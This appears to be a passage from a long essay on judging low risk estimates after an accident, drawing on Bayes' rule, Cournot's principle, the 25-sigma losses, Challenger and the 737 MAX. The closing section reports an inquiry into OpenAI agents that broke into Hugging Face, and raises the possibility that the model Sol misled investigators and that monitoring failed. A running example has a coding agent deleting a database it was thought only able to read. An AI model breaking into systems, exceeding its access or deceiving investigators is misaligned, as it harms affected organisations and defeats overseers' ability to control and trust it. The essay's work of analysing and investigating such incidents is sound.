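If nobody repairs the system, next year's risk is about 1.9%.

This is also a reply to the argument that people notice only the estimates that go wrong. The imagined 100,000 systems include all those that have no accident, and 200 of the 209 accidents still happen to systems with flawed estimates. With many estimates, an accident is likely to follow a sound one by chance eventually, but it is even more likely that an accident will expose a flawed one, unless there is good reason to think that nearly all of them are sound.

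A year without an accident raises the chance that the estimate is sound only from 90% to 90.2%, because even a system with a flawed estimate usually gets through a year safely. It would take about 264 such years to cancel the effect of one accident.

An accident is weaker evidence against a less extreme estimate. Suppose the assessor puts the risk at 1 in 10, and the true risk is 1 in 3 if that estimate is flawed. An accident then lowers the chance that the estimate is sound from 90% to 73% and raises next year's risk from about 12% to 16%. That is a reason to trust the estimate a little less, but not a good reason to discard it.

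Because no probability can be more than 1, the likelihood ratio favoring a rival estimate over an estimate of 1 in 10 can be at most 10. Someone who began 90% sure of the 1 in 10 estimate would still be at least 47% sure of it after one accident. Against an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio can be as high as 10,000. One accident can therefore count much more strongly against a very low estimate, for the same reason that such an estimate receives a heavy log penalty when the event happens.

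How much one accident discredits a rating of "very low" depends on what probability the rating means. Suppose the alternative is again a true risk of 1 in 50. One accident then reduces 90% confidence in the rating to 82% if "very low" means 1 in 100, and to less than 0.05% if it means 1 in a million.

### How the starting assumptions matter

The 90% in this example is an assumption, and a company's engineers might start with a much higher figure than its critics. The table varies only the initial chance that the estimate is sound. It keeps the stated risk at 1 in 10,000 and the risk under a flawed estimate at 1 in 50.

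| Chance the estimate is sound, before | Chance it is sound, after one accident | Annual risk, before | Annual risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.21% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 33% | 0.030% | 1.3% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 0.012% | 0.34% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.010% | 0.049% |

Only someone who was more than about 99.5% confident in the estimate before the accident can still think it was probably sound. But even someone who was 99.99% confident should now put the risk at nearly five times the earlier figure.

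The size of the rival risk also matters. If a flawed estimate would mean a true risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50, an accident lowers the probability that the estimate is sound from 90% to 47%, and next year's risk is only about 0.06%. Harmless flaws also weaken the conclusion. Suppose nine in ten of the possible flaws leave the true risk at 1 in 10,000, as the collider's flaw left the risk tiny. The initial chance of a flaw that matters is then 1% instead of 10%, and an accident raises it to 67% instead of 96%.

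In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues set out to estimate the rate of catastrophic failures that nobody had yet observed in an underwater robot. They found that the estimate was highly sensitive to the choice of prior, which engineers seldom know enough to justify. Their method therefore needs only a few bounds, such as the probability that the failure rate is below a certain level, and calculates the range of estimates from all priors within those bounds.

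A range is also useful after an accident. If people can agree only that the estimate had a 90% to 99% chance of being sound before the accident, that chance is now between 4% and 33%. They may still disagree about the assessor, but next year's risk is between 1.3% and 1.9% either way, so they have little to disagree about when deciding what to do with the system.

### Whether an improbable event can refute a probability

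Some mathematicians and philosophers have tried to judge a probability estimate without a prior. The difficulty is that a probability between zero and one is consistent with the event either happening or not happening. Cournot's principle addresses this by treating an event of very small probability as one that will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the idea from Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 to Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. Between them, Antoine-Augustin Cournot argued that probability theory has no real-world meaning without such a principle.

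Supporters of this view had to decide how low an estimate must be for one event to discredit it. The naturalist Buffon counted anything with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain. The mathematician Émile Borel thought people could neglect a probability of one in a million in ordinary life, but set the threshold at 10⁻¹⁵ for events on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the cosmos. By Borel's everyday standard, one accident would refute an estimate of one in a billion but not an estimate of one in 10,000.

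Borel and Kolmogorov accepted a strong form of the principle, which says that an improbable event singled out beforehand will not happen on a particular trial. If it does happen, the hypothesis that made it so improbable must be rejected. The Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov held the weaker view that such events happen very rarely over many trials, which allows for occasional exceptions.

Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and he faced the same difficulty with theories that only state probabilities. Genin (2022) explains in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* that Popper proposed a "methodological decision" to regard highly improbable events as ruled out, but would not say how improbable an event had to be. The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to supply a falsifying rule, using an idea that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. For each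 hypothesis, one chooses a standard event that would be highly improbable if the hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if that event occurs. Jerzy Neyman and Michael Redhead objected that many events fit this description. According to Genin, two such rules can give opposite results for every possible set of data.

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober rejects the whole approach because an improbable event counts against a hypothesis only if a rival made it more probable, as with the loaded die. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet 1,000 tosses must produce one such sequence.

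An accident could even support a low estimate. If the true risk could only be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, an accident would be evidence for an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

Particle physicists, however, do reject theories because of single results. *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018) describes it as standard practice to reject a theory if even one measurement differs from its prediction by more than a threshold set beforehand. This applies Cournot's principle. But Sober can explain why the practice succeeds, since physicists usually have another possible explanation, even if it is only a faulty detector.

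The same is true of very low risk estimates, because a flaw in the argument is always a rival possibility. One might object that "the argument was flawed somehow" is too vague to give the accident a probability. Sober makes this complaint against advocates of intelligent design, who say that evolution makes the eye improbable but cannot say how probable it would be under some unknown designer. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not A), the probability of the accident if the argument is flawed, is the hardest part of their formula to estimate.

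When the stated risk is very low, a rough idea of the risk under a flawed argument is enough to judge whether an accident discredits the estimate. If a reader is 90% sure that an estimate of one in a billion is sound, an accident makes a flaw the more probable explanation as long as the risk under a flawed argument was above about 1 in 110 million. For an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 1 in 1,100. For an estimate of 1 in 10, it is 90%, and few flaws are that bad.

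### The lottery objection

If a lottery win at odds of millions to one does not discredit those odds, it may seem unfair for an accident to discredit an assessor's estimate.

Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, imagine a state lottery with 10 million tickets. If a stranger who bought one ticket wins, the strong form of Cournot's principle gives the public no reason to doubt the draw, because the public hadn't singled out that ticket. But the stranger had singled it out by buying it, and so might conclude that someone had rigged the draw in the stranger's favour. Gurevich and Passmore answer that the principle applies to one event on one trial. When millions of people each single out a different ticket, a win by one of them is not surprising.

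A rule like the one Gillies wanted is harder to apply to a lottery. It must specify in advance which result would refute the claim that the draw was fair, but every ticket is equally improbable. Whichever ticket wins, the rule would reject the claim only if it had specified that ticket.

Sober's approach gives the most natural answer. If the draw was crooked but nobody knows whom it favoured, this stranger was no more likely to win than in a fair draw. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the win is no evidence that the draw was crooked. For the same reason, lotteries are not a counterexample to the argument-failure formula. A mistake in the lottery's odds would not usually make a particular stranger much more likely to win, so P(X | not A) is about the same as P(X | A). For the coding agent, P(X | not A) is much higher than P(X | A), because if the assessor wrongly believed that the agent could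 only read a database, the agent was far more likely to delete one than the estimate implied.

In Gurevich and Passmore's story, the lottery winner is Donna, who bought three tickets and is married to John, the president of the lottery. John protests that someone had to win and that Donna was as likely to win as anyone else with three tickets. Nobody had named her beforehand, so Cournot's principle in its usual form seems not to count against him. Gurevich and Passmore therefore widen the principle to allow an event to be specified afterwards, provided the specification is independent of the result. The description "a close friend or relative of the organiser won" is so short and obvious that anyone might have written it down before the draw.

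Suppose that if John cheated, he was equally likely to pick any of ten friends and relatives, including Donna. Her chance of winning was then 1 in 10, compared with 3 in 10 million in a fair draw, so the likelihood ratio is about 333,000. Someone who thought beforehand that 1 in 10,000 such lotteries were rigged in this way should now be 97% sure that John cheated, but someone who thought it was one in a million should be only 25% sure. Cournot's principle does not account for this difference in prior belief.

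Something similar happened in New Jersey, where Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk, drew lots for decades to decide which party went first on the ballot. By 1985 the Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws. If the draws had been fair, the probability of their winning at least 40 would have been about 1 in 52 billion. The state's Supreme Court suspected something was wrong and suggested changes to the procedure, but did not order them, and nobody punished Caputo. Gurevich and Passmore say their method can discredit only the hypothesis that the draws were fair and does not show who was to blame.

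### The 25-sigma losses of August 2007

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, had to explain why one of the bank's main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or sigma, measures the usual size of a fluctuation. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, a loss of at least two sigmas should occur on about one trading day in 44.

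Viniar had described several days of 25-sigma losses. Commentators at the time suggested that a loss of that size should happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a normal distribution, a five-sigma loss should happen on about one day in 14,000 years, an eight-sigma loss less than once in the history of the universe, and a 25-sigma loss about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. A 25-sigma loss is about as likely as winning the British National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

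Dowd and colleagues conceded that bad luck was possible, but asked whether investors would prefer the people managing their money to be incredibly unlucky or just incompetent. They also considered the defence that real losses have "fat tails", meaning extreme losses are much more common than the bell curve predicts. They called this true but irrelevant, because multiplying the probability by 10¹⁰⁰ would still leave it absurdly small.

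That reply understates how probable fat tails make extreme losses. Under one common fat-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a 25-sigma loss should come about once in 300 years. This counts against the bank's model, because the fat-tailed curve is the rival that Sober asks for, and it made such a loss on a single day about 10¹³² times more probable than the bell curve did. No reasonable prior in favour of the bell curve could outweigh that difference. An investor could therefore reject the model that produced the 25-sigma figure without deciding which fat-tailed curve was correct, or whether anyone at Goldman Sachs had been foolish.

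The market moves may have been less extreme than Viniar described. Salmon, in *One Question for David Viniar*, protested that the markets had been volatile but not outrageously so. *WARNING* (2010), a paper about economists' envy of physics, counts a common trading strategy's loss of about 25% over three days that month as a seven-sigma event, which has a probability of about one in a trillion under a normal distribution. The number of sigmas depends on how large the modeller thinks an ordinary fluctuation is, so someone who measures it in a calm year will be astonished by the next turbulent period. According to *WARNING*, a longer history of prices would not have helped much, because markets change.

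Before Goldman Sachs described its loss in sigmas, at least two partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had called the cause of its 1998 collapse a "10 sigma" event, and thought that this cleared them of incompetence. Nassim Taleb tells the story in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) and replies with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler: a person who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than about the table. A 10-sigma loss has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under the bell curve. Suppose someone began with odds of a million to one in favour of the bell curve, and the loss had only a one in a billion chance under a rival model. After the loss, the odds would be more than 100 million to one against the bell curve.

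The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the name "Viniar fallacy" for the mistake of treating a model's probability as a fact about the world, without asking how likely the model is to be accurate. In the argument-failure formula, Viniar reported P(X | A) and left out the other terms. The bank repeated the mistake in 2015, when Viniar's successor described a jump in the Swiss franc as a "20-plus standard deviation" event, as Kay noted at the time.

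### Rivals invented after the event

After an accident, anyone can invent a hypothesis that made it certain. A critic might say that the coding agent was bound to delete this database this week, and claim a likelihood ratio of 10,000 against an estimate of 1 in 10,000. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* calls it a classical problem that many other hypotheses, perhaps infinitely many, would have predicted the same data. If invented hypotheses counted in full, every low estimate would be discredited as soon as the event happened, however good the reasoning behind it.

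The remedy is to remember how improbable the invented hypothesis was before the accident. Go back to the estimate with a 10% chance of being flawed, and suppose that there are 50 possible flaws, all equally likely. Each would make one particular accident certain within a year, and each a different one. Once an accident has happened, the critic can point to the right flaw and say, correctly, that it made this accident certain. But before the accident that flaw had a probability of only 10% divided by 50, or 0.2%. Its weight against the estimate is

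$$0.002\times 1=0.1\times\tfrac{1}{50}$$

which is exactly the weight of the vaguer hypothesis in the original example. The chance that the estimate was sound is again about 4%. The critic gains nothing by being specific, unless the critic also forgets the other 49 flaws.

It is hard to give an honest prior to a hypothesis one has just invented, especially with hindsight bias. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for fitting one already known. *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020) calls this a very old battle, which set Mill against Peirce and Popper against Keynes. Under Bayes' rule, the date of a hypothesis makes no difference in itself, but a critic who wrote the hypothesis down before the accident can't have tailored it to fit the accident.

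Sober offers a test that works even when nobody wrote anything down beforehand. The test is whether a hypothesis's assumptions are supported by evidence that does not come from the event itself. The hypothesis "a designer made the eye with exactly these features" predicts the features only because its author put them in. Supporters of evolution could do the same by saying that natural selection gave the eye exactly these features, and then the features would not favor either hypothesis. A critic who says that the coding agent had permission to write to the live database can point to the access settings, which were the same the day before the deletion. But the destroyed data is not enough to support a claim that the agent was determined to destroy data.

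The general alternative, that the argument was flawed in some way, passes this test quite well. Its prior probability can be based on retractions, dosing errors and the assessor's own past corrections, none of which depend on the accident. The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to settle afterwards, because people who have just seen an accident will be inclined to set it high. An assessor can avoid most of that dispute by publishing three numbers at the start: the estimated risk, the chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is. For example, if an assessor announces a risk of 1 in 10,000, with a 10% chance of a flaw that would make it 1 in 50, readers can work out in advance how far to lower their trust if the accident happens.

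## The view that the reasoning should be judged, as accident investigators do

After an accident, readers with those three numbers can work out that the estimate was probably flawed. Somebody has to investigate to find out what the flaw was and whether it also affects the assessor's next estimate. Accident investigators hold that an incident is valuable mainly for the details it exposes.

An investigator asks which assumption failed, whether the assessor had considered that kind of failure, and what people knew beforehand. The coding agent's assessor wrongly assumed that the agent could only read the database, and so had not considered that it might delete data directly. The assessor could have discovered the mistake by checking the access settings.

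An investigation can also partly clear an assessor. In the earlier example of 100,000 estimates, accidents followed 9 sound estimates and 200 flawed ones. Suppose all 9 accidents that followed sound estimates happened in a way the assessor had allowed for, but only 20 of the other 200 did, because most of the flawed estimates had left something out. If investigators find that the assessor had allowed for the way an accident happened, the chance that the estimate was sound is 9 in 29, or 31%, up from 4% before the investigation, and if the assessor had not allowed for it, the chance is zero.

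The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear power, put the chance of a core-melting accident at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Over the next few decades the world's commercial reactors ran for a total of about 15,000 years and had three such accidents. If the study's figure was right, three or more would happen about 4% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, looked at the causes. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked adequate instruments, which the 1975 study had not considered, and at Chernobyl they made errors of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 years is close to what the 1975 study predicted. That study was therefore roughly right about the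 accidents it covered, and its error was in what it left out, which the number of accidents alone could not have shown.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organisation can learn from so few events. It can record more details of each event and collect several interpretations of it. It can also study events that almost happened, such as near misses, or imagine ones that might. A plane crash is one observation of how often planes crash, but it may provide hundreds of observations of how people maintained a part, reported a fault or overruled an objection.

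March and colleagues did not claim that either strategy was reliable. Members of an organisation have to agree on what happened before they can act together, but they can agree on a wrong interpretation. Near misses are especially ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can treat the event as evidence of danger, because two planes came so close, or of safety, because the pilot avoided the collision.

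### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. It was the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among the working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

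The chance of at least one loss within 25 flights is very different on the two figures:

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{25}\approx 0.00025\qquad 1-(1-0.01)^{25}\approx 0.22$$

The likelihood ratio is about 890 in favour of the engineers' figure. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and thought the engineers' was the only alternative, should have been about 10% sure of the managers' figure after the accident. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident favoured the managers' figure by a ratio of only about 1.3, because the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' figure and nearly 100% on the managers'.

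Anyone who knew the two figures could have done this calculation on the day of the accident. It discredits the managers' estimate, but it cannot show whether the engineers were right, because the true risk may have been higher still. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was

$$0.99^{24}\times 0.01\approx 0.0079$$

and if the risk was 1 in 10, it was

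$$0.9^{24}\times 0.1\approx 0.0080$$

The flight record gives almost no reason to prefer either figure to the other.

NASA later concluded that the risk had been close to 1 in 10. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier launches. Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12, while a press account carried by collectSPACE gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. All of these are about ten times the engineers' figure. If the risk was 1 in 10, NASA had an 8% chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss.

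Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. With a true risk near 1 in 10, that analysis would have given about 1 in 50. It would have corrected most of the managers' error, but not the part that came from dangers nobody had yet understood.

The investigation also showed how the managers had arrived at such a low figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that with special care NASA might get it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that because the shuttle did carry one, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".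 Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them. NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. In one case the gas had burned through a third of an O-ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would not fail until the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows that they misunderstood something, and the remaining two-thirds is not a margin of safety. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

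Temperature was the other clue. The launch was expected to take place at about 31°F, and engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference the night before. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were worried that cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. Teaching material from the University of Waterloo, based on a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, uses the meeting to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. The people on the call considered the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. They left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above.

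When all 23 flights are included, damage is clearly linked to cold. All four flights launched below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to these flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered their estimate to about 2%. The 13% is quite uncertain because no shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the model had to extrapolate far beyond the data.

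The statisticians knew what had destroyed Challenger when they chose to study temperature, but they didn't invent the hypothesis to fit the accident. Thiokol's engineers had raised it the night before the launch, and NASA already had the launch records that supported it. On 27 January, an independent reviewer could have rejected the case for launching.

The likelihood ratio of 890 would have been the same if an engine had exploded instead. NASA learned only from the investigation that it needed to redesign the joint, and the changes made after the accident cut the risk of losing a crew by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell significantly only after accidents revealed them. Investigating failures made other rockets safer too. The chance of losing an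 early Soyuz, Atlas or Delta fell by half after about 40 flights, which Benjamin and colleagues attribute to a policy of removing each unexpected cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down on a plane that was flying normally, and keep doing so after the pilots corrected it.

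Before the MAX entered service, Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within four seconds, leaving plenty of time to regain control. According to a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported in Insurance Journal (2020), the lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's stabiliser more than four times as far, but did not point this out to the FAA's certification engineers. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff did know about the change, according to Courthouse News.

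Boeing already had evidence against the four-second assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that at least six internal Boeing documents mentioned this test. The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing revised its assessment in 2016 and rated the failure as catastrophic if a pilot took longer than 10 seconds to react. In another internal analysis, Boeing accepted the danger from a failed sensor because it considered the failure extremely unlikely.

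On 29 October 2018 a sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned of "possible impact with terrain" (quoted in a U.S. House of Representatives briefing, 2019) and referred crews to existing procedures.

On 3 December the FAA finished calculating the risk to the whole fleet. It assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unintended activation of MCAS. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the system. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and allowed the planes to keep flying until then.

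The House committee's report, written by staff of its Democratic majority, describes this as a prediction of one fatal crash every two years for 30 years. That makes the danger before July sound greater than the FAA had calculated, because the prediction was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 planes and fewer than 400 were then in service. If the risk is proportional to the number of planes, the FAA's assumptions imply about one crash for every 9,600 years that a single plane is in service. At that rate, a fleet of about 400 would have had roughly a 3% chance of another crash by the end of July.

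Many people would ground an airliner for a 3% chance of losing everyone on board. But the 3% was based on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. If half of all crews would have failed, the same calculation gives a chance of about 75%.

The FAA did not need a second crash to doubt its assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. This was an ambiguous near miss of the kind that March and colleagues described. The FAA could take it as proof that pilots were able to cope, but it also meant that one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had failed. If only one crew in 100 would fail, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. (This slightly overstates the evidence, because nobody would have been counting crews if the second one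 had landed safely too.)

In December, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing had treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, and had not redone its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful. It nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rules, and in early 2019 the FAA agreed. In February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, described the Lion Air accident to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes between that accident and 10 March, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

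Steve Dickson, who later led the FAA, defended the agency's December decision not to ground the planes. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough. Bahrami told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. Relying on pilots is a legitimate way to design a plane, but it makes their reaction time one of the most important numbers in the risk estimate, and Boeing had worse evidence for that number than for any other.

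Republicans on the committee responded to the inspector general's review by saying that the FAA had followed its certification process but that some of its assumptions needed re-examination, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*. HSToday reported that the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Both accounts are consistent with a process that complied with the rules but relied on wrong assumptions, so a reviewer who checked only for compliance would have approved the estimate.

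The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and revise its handbook for calculating risk after an accident. The guidance was a decade old, and the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how people behave in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The FAA accepted these recommendations.

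### Flaws behind systems that never fail

One objection to judging the reasoning is that investigators always find flaws once they look. Any large organisation's files contain waived requirements and ignored emails, and an investigator who knows an accident followed will tend to see them as warnings. Another objection is that flawed reasoning also lies behind systems that never fail. If so, finding a flaw after an accident may do very little to explain why it happened.

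Suppose investigators find a serious flaw in the reasoning behind 95 of every 100 estimates that were followed by an accident. If they would also find one behind 80 of every 100 estimates that were not, the likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, and finding the flaw hardly helps to explain the accident. If they would find one behind only 10, the ratio is 9.5. Investigators rarely know how common such flaws are when no accident follows, because they are not paid to examine systems that are working.

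These objections do not justify the estimate. Boeing's four-second assumption would have been a poor basis for a safety rating even if no sensor had ever failed. The objections matter more for judging the assessor and deciding what to do next. If most assessors reason equally badly, replacing this one will not make anyone safer, and the whole profession needs better methods.

The remedy is to review comparable estimates where nothing went wrong, with the same care and preferably the same investigators. Feynman did this after the Challenger accident. The shuttle's three main engines had worked perfectly on its last flight, and he asked whether an equally detailed investigation of them would have found the same faults the commission had found in the booster programme. He looked at the engines and the avionics (the shuttle's computers, sensors and controls).

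He found much the same problem in the engines. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA meant to use the others. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA weakened the rule in stages. It eventually allowed blades to run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, as long as one set had run when engineers found cracks in it. Officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

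Feynman thought the work on the computer software, by contrast, was of the highest quality, and he saw no sign of gradually slipping standards. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as very serious. They had found only about six unexpected errors in the history of the programme. He was less impressed by the sensors, because NASA was still using some unreliable ones 18 months after discovering the problem.

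Feynman's comparison answers part of the first objection, because he found serious flaws in some parts of the shuttle programme and not in others. It also supports the second objection. He criticised the reasoning about the main engines, but they never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, so someone who judged that reasoning only by its results would have called it sound. NASA did improve the engines considerably in later years.

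Others extended the review beyond the cause of the accident. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) independently audited how NASA identified and ranked hazards across the shuttle. The same year, NASA invited the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study any parts of the shuttle she chose. She explains in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she picked the heat-resistant tiles, which had played no part in the Challenger accident, because astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about them. Her analysis identified debris hitting the tiles as one of the main dangers. In 2003 insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and punctured the front edge of its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. She had not predicted that exact accident, since the foam hit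 a carbon panel rather than a tile, but more than a decade earlier she had found a closely related danger by studying a part that had not failed.

A comparison is fairer if the reviewers do not know which system had the accident. That was impossible with the shuttle, but a company could remove the names and dates from several AI risk estimates and ask outside reviewers to identify the weakest assumptions. If the estimate that preceded the incident looked no worse than the others, the company would have reason to worry about all of them.

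### The inquiry at OpenAI

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to record such incidents and investigate the worst of them in depth. Under the proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would ask what motives had driven the agents, how training had produced those motives, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

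OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the attack. The access METR described in August was considerably narrower than what it had asked for in July.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI provided or agreed to |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
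| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |

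OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account related activity began in May and continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The investigators could not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

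OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It said OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

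METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The investigators said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credited OpenAI with inviting independent researchers, but objected that the company chose them and decided what they saw. It also pointed out that the investigators had too much material to read and relied heavily on Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that Sol had misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators full editorial independence and the kind of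 access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

Official investigators do not always get everything they want either. The FAA refused to give the House committee its internal messages about the December 2018 calculation, and the committee never established which senior officials had known about it. But the committee chose its own questions, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. It could also publish its complaint about the FAA without the FAA's permission.

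The limits on scope probably mattered more than OpenAI's right to remove information. METR's finding that nothing important was missing from the report is reassuring about the seven questions, but judging a risk estimate requires answers to others. In June, METR had been reassured partly because it thought OpenAI would catch any worse misbehaviour by Sol. The investigators could not learn whether that assumption had failed without examining OpenAI's monitoring and its response to earlier warnings, both of which were out of scope. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* to learn why the safeguards failed. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate that report's key findings.

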